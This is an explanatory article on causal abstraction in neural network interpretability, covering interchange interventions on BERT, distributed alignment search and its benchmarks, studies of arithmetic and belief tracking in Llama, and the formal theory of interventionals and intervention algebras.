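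They tested several networks, including BERT, a widely used language model. After training on the existing collection, BERT got 94.4 percent of the examples without negation right, but only 2.2 percent of those with it. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so BERT was almost always giving the answer that would have been right without the "not". This happened because only 38 of the training examples had negation in both sentences. After some further training on negated examples, BERT scored 90 percent on other negated examples whose changed words had not appeared in that training.

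The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two changed words is more general. The algorithm reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not" and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, the base might be a negated pair in which "trees" becomes "elms", so the first sentence entails the second. In the source, "pugs" becomes the more general "dogs". If the swapped activations carry the relation, the network's answer for the base should change from entailment to neutral.

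The researchers considered 36 places in BERT, three in each of its 12 layers. The three positions were the two changed words and a marker at the start of the text, which BERT uses to produce its answer. Probes could detect the relation at 34 of the 36 places, so probing did little to narrow the search. Testing every pair at every place would have taken almost 300 million swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore tried a sample of swaps at every place and chose the most promising place, which was in the third layer, above the changed word in the second sentence. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair of examples.

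The algorithm did not describe BERT on the whole dataset, so the researchers searched for subsets within which every swap gave the predicted result. They found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They required some of the swaps in each subset to change the output. Otherwise a place in BERT that had no effect on the output could pass, because swapping between two examples with the same relation should change nothing.

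Together the four subsets cover about 9 percent of the examples. Geiger and colleagues calculated that if each swap had produced a random answer, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below one in 100 million. Beating chance is weak evidence for the algorithm, because similar sentences tend to produce similar activations in any network, so the answers would not be random even if the algorithm were wrong. The makeup of the largest subset is more informative. It used only 13 of the 69 specific nouns in the dataset, so BERT seems to have followed the algorithm for some families of words, at least at this place in the network. The search was far from exhaustive, so larger subsets may exist.

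Other researchers had already intervened inside networks. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and others had altered a language model's internal state and made its verbs agree with their subjects more often. Jesse Vig and others had traced gender bias to a small set of neurons. The 2020 study added a comparison with an explicit algorithm. It credited a 2017 paper by Thomas Icard for the insight that one can treat an algorithm as a causal model. But it did not use the theory of abstraction, and its conclusion described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

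### The 2021 comparison of two networks

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* supplied the theory by stating the hypothesis as a constructive abstraction. It used a much harder set of sentences, which Geiger, Ignacio Cases, Lauri Karttunen and Christopher Potts created in 2019. Their program built pairs of sentences from templates containing quantifiers such as "every" and "some", negation, adjectives and adverbs, and used natural logic to label them. For example, it labeled "every silly professor sells not every book" and "every silly professor sells not every chair" as neutral. In the hardest version, the training examples contain just enough information for a simple symbolic program to work out the rest.

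Geiger and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. Both learned the training examples almost perfectly, but BERT scored 88.5 percent on the test and the LSTM 46.3 percent. Without pretraining on large amounts of general text, BERT scored only about 49 percent.

The natural-logic algorithm compares the two sentences word by word and then phrase by phrase. It works out, for instance, how "stale bread" relates to "bread", and combines such results until it has the relation between the whole sentences. The researchers took 13 of these intermediate results and wrote a simplified algorithm for each, with that result as the only intermediate variable. For each algorithm they tried dozens of places in the network. At each place they ran a million swaps, one for every ordered pair from a sample of 1,000 examples that the network had answered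 correctly. They then looked for the largest subset of examples within which every swap gave the predicted result and at least one swap should have changed the answer. Some of the results were:

| Intermediate result | Largest subset in BERT (of 1,000) | Largest subset in the LSTM (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the object noun phrases | 383 | 7 |
| Relation between the negations | 214 | 7 |
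| Relation between the object adjectives | 141 | 9 |
| Relation between the subject quantifiers | 131 | 7 |
| Relation between the subject adjectives | 67 | 25 |
| Relation between the subject nouns | 55 | 12 |

BERT's best result came from the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. On those 383 examples, BERT computed the relation between the two object phrases and used it in its answer. The LSTM's low scores show that a network can train on the task and answer examples correctly without scoring well on this measure.

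These figures are subset sizes, not IIAs. A subset of 383 examples contains 383² = 146,689 ordered pairs, so it guarantees only that about 15 percent of the million swaps passed. The IIA could be much higher, because swaps outside the subset may have passed too. Geiger and colleagues preferred subsets because the abstraction holds without exception inside one, but the subset's size gives no information about what BERT does with the other 617 examples.

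They also tried 22 variants of the best algorithm, adding a word to the phrase or removing one or two. None did better, which they took as support for the original. But the variant that added the first sentence's subject noun reached 372 examples, 11 fewer than the original. With a single sample of 1,000, that gap is too small to settle exactly which words BERT combines at this place. Many other variants did far worse, some below 150, so the evidence against them is stronger.

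Probes again detected the relation in almost every location, but swapping activations changed the answer as predicted in only a few. Geiger and colleagues concluded that much of the information in BERT's activations does not affect its answers.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Researchers can also use the same test to train the network. In interchange intervention training, which runs alongside ordinary training, they treat the algorithm's prediction after a swap as the correct answer and adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to that answer. Weights before the swapped place affect the output through both the base run and the source run, so they receive two corrections. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proved that if the error on the swaps is zero, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

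Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks that both are 1. The network computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. When both inputs are 1 the total is 1.05, and for any other input it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap h₁. The algorithm has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". The network has 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". On ordinary inputs the network gets above 1 only because each internal number includes a little of the other input. Counting both variables and all 16 ordered pairs for each, 26 of the 32 swaps pass, an IIA of 81.25 percent. After a single step of interchange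 intervention training, all 32 pass.

The researchers then tried three larger tasks. In the first, each image contained four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer. A 0, 1, 2 or 3 pointed to the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 to the bottom left, and anything higher to the bottom right. The training images never showed certain digits in certain corners, for example a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, so the test measured whether the network had learned the general rule. The test results were:

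| Training method | Correct answers (%) | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task training, which makes each digit readable from its part of the network | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task training | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| Interchange intervention training, without swaps between corners | 0.09 | 16.88 |

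The last row affects how to read the others. The successful version also swapped activations from one corner's part of the network into another's, so the network learned that a digit means the same wherever it appears. Without those swaps, the method was no better than ordinary training. Exchanging the digits in the images themselves taught the network much the same thing and raised accuracy to 90.90 percent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning that the corners are interchangeable, and swapping internal activations added a few percentage points.

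In the second task, a network had to carry out commands by moving to an object on a grid. For new combinations involving size, interchange intervention training raised the share of correct action sequences from 41.67 to 65.65 percent, and combining it with multi-task training raised the share to 74.84 percent. For new combinations involving colour, multi-task training alone did slightly better than interchange intervention training alone. Networks still did poorly on commands that required movement in a new direction, scoring zero with ordinary training, 0.26 percent with interchange intervention training and 14.72 percent with the combination.

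The third task was the quantifier dataset from the 2021 study. When the researchers assigned the intermediate variable to BERT's sixth layer or a later one, interchange intervention training brought both the test score and the IIA close to 100 percent. Training on extra sentences made by exchanging phrases also produced nearly perfect answers, but the IIA stayed very low. This is the clearest case in the three studies of two networks that give the same answers by different means.

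All this depended on choosing a good alignment map by hand. In the image task, training worked when the researchers matched each quarter of an early layer to the corner of the image directly below it, and failed when they used layers close to the output. A large network has far too many possible maps to test them all, and the Stanford AI Lab's post describes using probes and other measures to guess which ones to test. The group later developed distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions in a network's activations.

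The Stanford group soon also used interchange intervention training to make small language models match the internal workings of larger ones, and to build networks that predict how a concept, such as the quality of a restaurant's food, affects another network's judgement of a review. The software library *pyvene* (2024) let other researchers run swaps and train with them in a few lines of code. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applied the method to networks that predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes.

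### A linguistics student, a linguist and a philosopher

In January 2023 Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard brought the theory together in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*. Geiger and Potts belonged to Stanford's linguistics department and Icard to its philosophy department. They extended interchange interventions to algorithms with several intermediate variables, and showed that IIA is a variant of the existing measures of approximate abstraction. A later version of the paper, with eleven authors, appeared in a journal in 2025.

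According to Geiger's CV, Geiger took a bachelor's degree in Symbolic Systems and a master's in computer science, both in 2019, and completed a doctorate in linguistics in December 2023 with Potts and Icard as advisers. Icard has also taught Minds and Machines, the introductory course in Symbolic Systems. Geiger began working on components of the method as an undergraduate, spending a summer building an artificial inference dataset from logical models and writing a prize-winning honours thesis, also under Potts and Icard, on whether neural networks can do natural logic. In spring 2020 Geiger gave a guest lecture on causal abstraction and neural networks to the philosophy department's logic seminar.

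Icard's background is in philosophy and logic. Stanford University's profile lists Icard as professor of philosophy and, by courtesy, of computer science. It lists no degrees, but Icard's papers in logic journals go back to 2011, so Icard almost certainly trained in the field. The earliest are on provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about provability. One has "interpretability logics" in its title, but that is a branch of mathematical logic unrelated to neural networks. In 2012 Icard published a paper on inclusion and exclusion in natural language, part of the research on monotonicity that the 2020 study drew on. Icard's courses in 2025–26 included mathematical logic, metalogic and mechanistic interpretability.

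Potts, a linguist, worked on all three studies and the 2019 dataset. In 2019 and 2020, Potts and Geiger shared a Facebook research grant for designing fair but difficult language tests. Both belong in the separate count for linguistics and Symbolic Systems, although much of Geiger's doctoral research was about causal models.

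## Distributed alignment search and the groups that use it

By 2022 the Stanford group could test whether a set of neurons represented a variable, but someone still had to choose the neurons, and the test assumed that each variable had its own. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed both limits with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where a variable is represented in a layer's activations.

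### Why single neurons are usually the wrong unit

In 1986 Paul Smolensky and other researchers argued that a network can represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, and that one neuron can take part in many such patterns. Swapping whole neurons can then give a misleading result. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another small network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

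h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The total is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The proposed algorithm again stores the two inputs in separate variables, and the obvious alignment map gives each variable one neuron. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two 1s, so it predicts "true". But swapping h₁ gives the network 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false".

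The first test failed only because it used the wrong axes. The network does keep its two inputs separate, but its weights rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, and h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of the rotated point. Rotating it back recovers the inputs. Swapping the first recovered number and then rotating the point forward again makes the network output "true", and every other swap of this kind passes too.

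### How DAS works

A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. An orthogonal matrix, R, describes the same point using new axes, which are at right angles to one another like the old ones. Each new axis is a direction in the space, or in other words a fixed mixture of neurons. DAS looks for a matrix that puts the variable on a few of the new axes:

1. Choose a place in the network and the number of new axes, k, that the variable will occupy. Start with a random R.
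2. Freeze the network and the algorithm, so that only R can change.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations at that place, h_b and h_s.
4. Multiply both by R.
5. Overwrite the first k numbers from the base run with those from the source run, and keep the other numbers.
6. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to return to the original axes, and let the base run continue from there.
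7. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R slightly to bring the two closer.
8. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure the IIA.

Steps 4 to 6 amount to the formula

h_new = R⁻¹( K R h_b + S R h_s )

where S keeps the first k numbers and sets the rest to zero, and K does the reverse.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that the variable lies along their sum. The base activations are (3, 1) and the source activations are (5, 5). The new axes are the sum and the difference of the two neurons, each divided by √2 so that R doesn't stretch anything:

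- The base becomes (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 on the sum axis and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 on the difference axis.
- The source becomes (5 + 5)/√2 = 7.07 and (5 − 5)/√2 = 0.
- Swapping only the sum gives (7.07, 1.41).
- Returning to the original axes gives (7.07 + 1.41)/√2 = 6 for the first neuron and (7.07 − 1.41)/√2 = 4 for the second.

The new activations, (6, 4), have the source's sum of 10 and the base's difference of 2. Swapping whole neurons can't produce this combination. Swapping the first neuron gives (5, 1), with a sum of 6, and swapping the second gives (3, 5), with a sum of 8. Swapping both gives the right sum but loses the base's difference, which the network may be using for something else.

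For a single direction there is a shorter formula. If u is an arrow of length 1 along that direction, then

h_new = h_b + u (u · (h_s − h_b))

In the example, the source minus the base is (2, 4), and its component along the sum direction is (3, 3). Adding this component to the base, (3, 1), gives (6, 4) again.

DAS measures error the same way as interchange intervention training but doesn't change the network's weights, so an alignment it finds describes the network as it already was. But the search is powerful, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that a learned direction can sometimes change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

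### The first experiments

The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to do this perfectly and tested three algorithms. The first stores whether the objects in each pair match, the second stores this only for the left pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the last step. With 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspaces tried, the IIAs in the first layer were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.52, respectively. Guessing would score about 0.50. A search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60 for the first algorithm.

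The researchers then trained a second matrix to locate the first object's identity within the subspace for the left pair. It scored 0.51, so that subspace seems to represent the relation between the objects but not their identities.

A similar check on BERT gave the opposite result. BERT had been trained on the negation dataset from 2020 until it made no mistakes. The algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contain "not" and another for whether one changed word entails the other. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth layer, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. But the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into smaller parts for the words themselves, with IIAs of 0.97 and 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so a perfect IIA can't show by itself that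 a network has already computed the relation.

These scores come from the pairs that trained R, so they don't measure how well the directions would work on new pairs. The paper also prints the same nine scores for the neuron search on BERT as on the equality networks, which looks like a copying error.

### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

The user of DAS still has to choose k. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, a full search would mean running DAS 1,024 times at every place. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace together with R. It gives each new axis a weight, m, between 0 and 1, for the share of its value that comes from the source:

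h_new = R⁻¹( (1 − m) ∘ R h_b + m ∘ R h_s )

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The weights are close to 1 between two learned boundaries and close to 0 outside them. The boundaries are blurred at first, which lets training move them gradually. They sharpen as training goes on, and at the end each weight becomes 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions. They told Alpaca to say yes only if a price fell within a certain range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and it answered correctly 85 percent of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

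| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, because a network that stores both checks also fits an algorithm that stores only one. The other two algorithms did little better than random directions. IIA can slightly exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

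The directions also worked on new inputs. When Wu and colleagues learned one set with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it with $2.51 to $5.51, the IIA was 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they put unrelated text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On 1,000 examples that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the IIA was still 0.71, which suggests Alpaca was using the same method and narrowly missing the answer.

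Each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions, but the subspaces can be much larger. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to find the carried 1 in four-digit addition. In both versions of the model, the subspace for the carry took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so its location is much less precise.

### The people who built DAS

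Geiger and Zhengxuan Wu are joint first authors of both papers, with Icard and Potts among the other authors. Wu's CV lists a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from Case Western Reserve University in 2015 and a master's in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017. Wu then worked until 2022 as an engineer at the software company VMware, on a system for managing data centres, and took a master's in Symbolic Systems at Stanford during the last two of those years. From 2022 to 2026 Wu did a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, advised by Potts and Christopher Manning.

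Wu's training is very different from that of Beckers or Eberhardt, whose degrees include philosophy. Wu's earliest listed papers are about helping people change their habits online and about emotion in stories. During the doctorate, Wu published several papers on causal abstraction, but also worked on steering language models and on how many scientific papers contain text written by AI. Wu therefore belongs in the separate count for Symbolic Systems. Since 2025 Wu has also been a research fellow at Transluce.

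Noah Goodman, the last author of both papers, had already worked on interchange intervention training. Both papers list Goodman at Stanford but mention no degrees, so they don't show whether Goodman belongs in either count.

### The 2025 benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared DAS with competing methods on shared tasks. Its 23 authors come from twelve institutions, including Boston University, the Technion in Israel, Northeastern University and Stanford. Geiger, who co-invented DAS, was one of the benchmark's three leaders.

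One of DAS's main competitors was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Interpretability researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. The benchmark used a learned mask to select the autoencoder features that best matched each variable, and did the same with single neurons. The simplest method swapped all the activations at a given location.

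The tasks included:

- **Multiple choice:** questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. One variable is the position of the right answer in the list, and another is its letter.
- **Addition:** sums of two-digit numbers, where the variable is the carried 1. For 17 + 25 there is a carry, and for 30 + 47 there isn't. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.
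- **Facts about cities:** the variables are a city's country, continent and language. A swap should change one without changing the others.

The table shows some of the scores, as IIA percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colours (Gemma-2 2B) | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
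| Answer letter, colours (Gemma-2 2B) | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer position, science (Llama-3.1 8B) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| City's continent (Llama-3.1 8B) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country (Gemma-2 2B) | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carried 1 (Llama-3.1 8B) | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carried 1 (Gemma-2 2B) | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

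DAS had the best average in every test except the carry in Gemma. It also did best on a task about who receives something in a sentence, which used a different measure of error. Autoencoder features never had a better average than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it builds directions for the particular variable, while the other methods choose from a fixed set. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its scores as a target for methods that find features without being told what to look for. The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer, since the same kind of mask selected both.

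The method with the highest average score does not always have the highest score in its best layer. Swapping all the activations in Gemma's best layer transfers the answer letter every time, because the model has already computed the letter by then. Finding the answer's position is harder because the method must separate it from the letter.

No method found the carry convincingly, and the scores for Gemma were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggested that these models might not use a carry at all, or might represent it in a way that no set of straight directions can capture. They invited other researchers to submit better methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition that used the benchmark, methods that allowed for non-linear representations were substantially better at locating variables.

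### Making the search faster

DAS has to run separately at each candidate place, which can take hours. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) shortened this by first working out where to look. Over many pairs of inputs, they record how swapping each high-level variable changes the algorithm's output and how swapping the activations at each place changes the network's output. They match the two sets of records using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about pairing two collections with the smallest total mismatch, and then run DAS only at the places that match best.

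| Task | Ordinary DAS | DAS guided by PLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 4-bit binary numbers, small network | IIA 0.991 in 55 seconds | IIA 0.991 in 15 seconds |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | IIA 0.896 in 510 minutes | IIA 0.875 in 25 minutes |

In the multiple-choice task, PLOT made the search about 20 times faster. Nearly all the lost accuracy was in finding the answer's position, where IIA fell from 0.922 to 0.881.

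PLOT can also work without DAS. On the equality task, using only single neurons, it reached an IIA of 0.993 on new pairs in about four seconds, while DAS reached 0.997 in about three minutes. The neuron search in the first DAS paper had reached only 0.60, but it tried only sliding windows of neurons, whereas PLOT can combine any neurons and make the swap up to 16 times stronger. Part of DAS's early advantage may therefore have come from being compared with a weak neuron search, although the networks were also different. On binary addition, PLOT reached only 0.792 with neurons, compared with its best score without DAS of 0.936.

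All three authors list Cornell University as their affiliation, without a department.

### Arithmetic and beliefs in Llama

Llama-3.1 8B can answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so one might have expected Llama to move six steps round the circle instead.

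They used DAS to follow three variables through the network: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before a block of neurons in layer 18, they could swap either of the first two with an IIA above 95 percent. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the answer appeared. DAS gave almost the same results for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, although the researchers had trained it separately on each. The subspaces had only 8 or 16 dimensions.

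This suggested that all four tasks share one mechanism, which the researchers tested by swapping activations between tasks. Activations from "6 + 8 =", put into a question about months, should make Llama answer "February". These swaps succeeded about as often as Llama answers questions about months correctly. In the other direction, activations from the August question should make Llama complete a sum with 14. These swaps gave the predicted number, or a number exactly 100 too high, in over 60 percent of cases, and never produced the name of a month. Llama often had the right sum even when it answered a question about months incorrectly, since 63 percent of the swaps from those questions still gave the correct sum.

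Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in that block. The neurons form clusters, each handling a wave that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, or at some other interval that suits base-10 arithmetic. This resembles the Fourier method that researchers found in the small network for clock arithmetic, except that the waves don't repeat every 12 months or 7 days. Adding with waves may explain why the benchmark had trouble finding a carry in the same model, since a network that adds this way may not need one. Feucht and colleagues are affiliated with the interpretability company Goodfire and with Northeastern, the Technion, Harvard and Stanford.

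In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model keeps track of what different people believe. They wrote simple stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, then asked Llama-3-70B what one of them believes a container holds. Their algorithm numbers the people, containers and drinks in order of appearance. It finds the number of the right drink, then uses that number to look up the drink's name.

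Suppose the base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer is coffee. In the source story the answer is tea, which is mentioned first. If the swapped activations hold the name of the drink, Llama should answer "tea". If they hold only its position, Llama should answer with the first drink in the base story, beer, which is not the right answer in either run. At the last word of the question, swaps in layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer". Beyond layer 56 they gave "tea" in all 80 cases. Llama therefore seems to carry the drink's position for many layers before it retrieves the name.

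The evidence covers only short, templated stories on which the model answered correctly, although the mechanism also appeared in two other models and on a second dataset. Prakash and colleagues learned masks that select from a fixed set of directions, and also swapped whole activations, rather than using DAS. Prakash and co-author David Bau are at Northeastern, and Yonatan Belinkov is at the Technion. All three also worked on the benchmark.

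### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

Models also have to track which things belong together. For example, a text might contain "John fills a cup with beer", followed by similar statements about other people. Earlier work suggested that a model answers "Who filled a cup?" by finding the position of the right statement in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, proposed two further mechanisms. In one, the model uses the word "cup" in the question to find the person bound to it. In the other, it follows a pointer directly to the answer. This pointer fails if someone copies it into a text that doesn't contain the answer. The researchers wrote each mechanism as a causal model with one intermediate variable. ML Anthology's *Geiger, Atticus* lists this paper and the one on beliefs under ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

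The position mechanism works well for statements near the start and end of the list but poorly for those in the middle. A single IIA hides this pattern. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find such patterns automatically, which revives the search for subsets in the Stanford studies of 2020 and 2021. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
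2. Find a candidate place for the variable, with DAS or another method.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them pass in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

With ten statements in the list, only 24 percent of the possible links existed for the position mechanism in Gemma-2 2B. The group of inputs where it worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs on which the mechanism had an IIA of 90 percent, and for a classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features, the figure was 98 percent. Autoencoder features did poorly at locating variables in the benchmark, but here they predicted well where an explanation would hold.

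DAS can also help improve a hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, to compute "(A and B) or C". This always has the same value as "(A or C) and (B or C)", so the network's answers would be the same whichever version it used. They began with an algorithm with one variable, the final answer, and DAS found an early place in the network where this algorithm scored about 0.78. The swaps worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" is false. On those inputs the answer equals C, so this place seems to carry C. The researchers then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which showed that the network follows the first version.

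A high IIA within a group of inputs sometimes means little. Li and colleagues also tested MDAS, a variant of DAS meant to change one fact about a city without changing the others. MDAS had an IIA of only 14.3 percent for a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B. Sorting the inputs produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with IIAs of around 98 percent. But a subspace with no effect would also pass swaps between two English-speaking cities, because the correct answer stays the same. Li and colleagues concluded that MDAS had found a few coarse clusters and no general representation of language. Four of the five authors, including Icard, are at Stanford, and Geiger is at Goodfire.

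### Language researchers and DAS

Geiger's course lecture *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists 17 interpretability papers that explicitly use causal abstraction, many of them about language. DAS has spread mainly among researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. The first DAS paper appeared at a conference on causal learning, but most later work has appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

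Some of these researchers use DAS to study grammar. In "I know what she bought", the word "what" fills a gap after "bought". In 2025, Sasha Boguraev, Potts and Kyle Mahowald published a study of whether models handle different English constructions of this kind in the same way. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) examines how models learn the link between filler and gap. It takes the model's activation along one direction from a sentence with a filler and swaps it into a sentence without one. If that direction carries the link, the model should then predict a question mark at the gap instead of a word such as "him".

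*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) applies DAS to phrases that tend to block such links. For example, English speakers don't usually say "What did she buy bread and?" *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares fillers and gaps across languages. It leaves German and Dutch out of one comparison because their verbs come at the end of subordinate clauses. All three studies learn a single direction at each place, so their swap is the same operation as in the two-neuron example.

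*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model keeps using the pronoun that a text has given for a person. It uses the version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace.

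## The general theory and the logic behind it

Distributed alignment search swaps a quantity that several neurons carry together without changing anything else in those neurons. The definitions from 2017 to 2019 don't cover this operation, because their interventions set whole variables to chosen values. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues generalised the definitions to include it and argued that many interpretability methods are special cases of one theory. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025, and Beckers was one of its reviewers.

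### Interventions that build on the old rule

The network from the previous section that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1 can serve as an example throughout. Here it also has a spare neuron, h₃, and two output neurons, t and f:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
h₃ = x₁
t = h₁ + h₂
f = 1.8

The answer is "true" if t is greater than f. Neither h₁ nor h₂ holds an input by itself, but two mixtures of them do, apart from rounding:

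a = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁
b = 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ = x₂

Suppose that the input is (0, 1) and a researcher wants to set a to 1 without disturbing b. Geiger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of operation:

- A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, such as h₁ = 0.94.
- A soft intervention replaces the rule with a different rule, such as h₁ = 0.94 − 0.34x₂.
- An interventional takes the old rules and turns them into new ones, for instance by doubling whatever the old rule for h₁ gives.

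Hard interventions can't do this for every input, because h₁ and h₂ should become 0.94 and 0.34 if b is 0, but 0.60 and 1.28 if b is 1. Soft interventions would work in the untouched network, where x₂ can be used in place of b. But if b had already been changed, soft interventions would restore its original value.

An interventional avoids both problems. It computes h₁ and h₂ by the old rules, whatever those are by now, works out b from them, and returns

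h₁ = 0.94 − 0.34b
h₂ = 0.34 + 0.94b

With the input (0, 1), b is 1, so t becomes 1.88 and the answer is "true", as it would be for (1, 1). The idea has a precedent in philosophy of science, where in 2007 Eberhardt and Richard Scheines discussed interventions that depend on the old rule.

### When an operation behaves like setting a variable

Interventionals include every way of turning one causal model into another with the same variables, and most of them are nothing like setting a variable to a value. For example, if a variable is always 0 or 1, an interventional can change its rule to "1 minus whatever the old rule gives". Applying this interventional twice restores the original model, whereas setting the variable to 1 twice has the same effect as doing it once.

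Hard interventions obey two laws:

- If two interventions set different variables, their order doesn't matter.
- If two interventions set the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one.

An intervention algebra is a set of operations that combine in exactly the same way as the hard interventions on some set of variables. One of the paper's examples is changing single digits of a whole number. Setting the tens digit of 352 to 9 and the units digit to 0 gives 390 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 4 is the same as just setting it to 4. Each digit therefore behaves as a variable, although the model has only one variable for the whole number. The operations on a and b in the small network form an intervention algebra for the same reason.

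In Theorem 20, Geiger and colleagues proved that the two laws are enough to build an intervention algebra from any collection of basic operations sorted into groups. For example, "a to 0" and "a to 1" might form one group, and "b to 0" and "b to 1" another. The construction takes every finite sequence of these operations and counts two sequences as the same if the two laws can turn one into the other. In the resulting algebra, each group acts as a variable and its operations act as the variable's values.

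The proof puts every sequence into a standard form. It deletes any operation followed later by another from the same group, then sorts the remaining operations by group in a fixed order. For example, "a to 1, b to 0, a to 0" becomes "b to 0, a to 0" and then "a to 0, b to 0". Two sequences count as the same exactly when their standard forms are identical, and each standard form matches one hard intervention on the new variables.

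Theorem 21 applies this to soft interventions on single variables, which also obey the two laws. In the thermostat, "let current flow when the bend is below zero" and "let current flow when the dial is above 20" would be two values of a new variable that represents the rule for the current.

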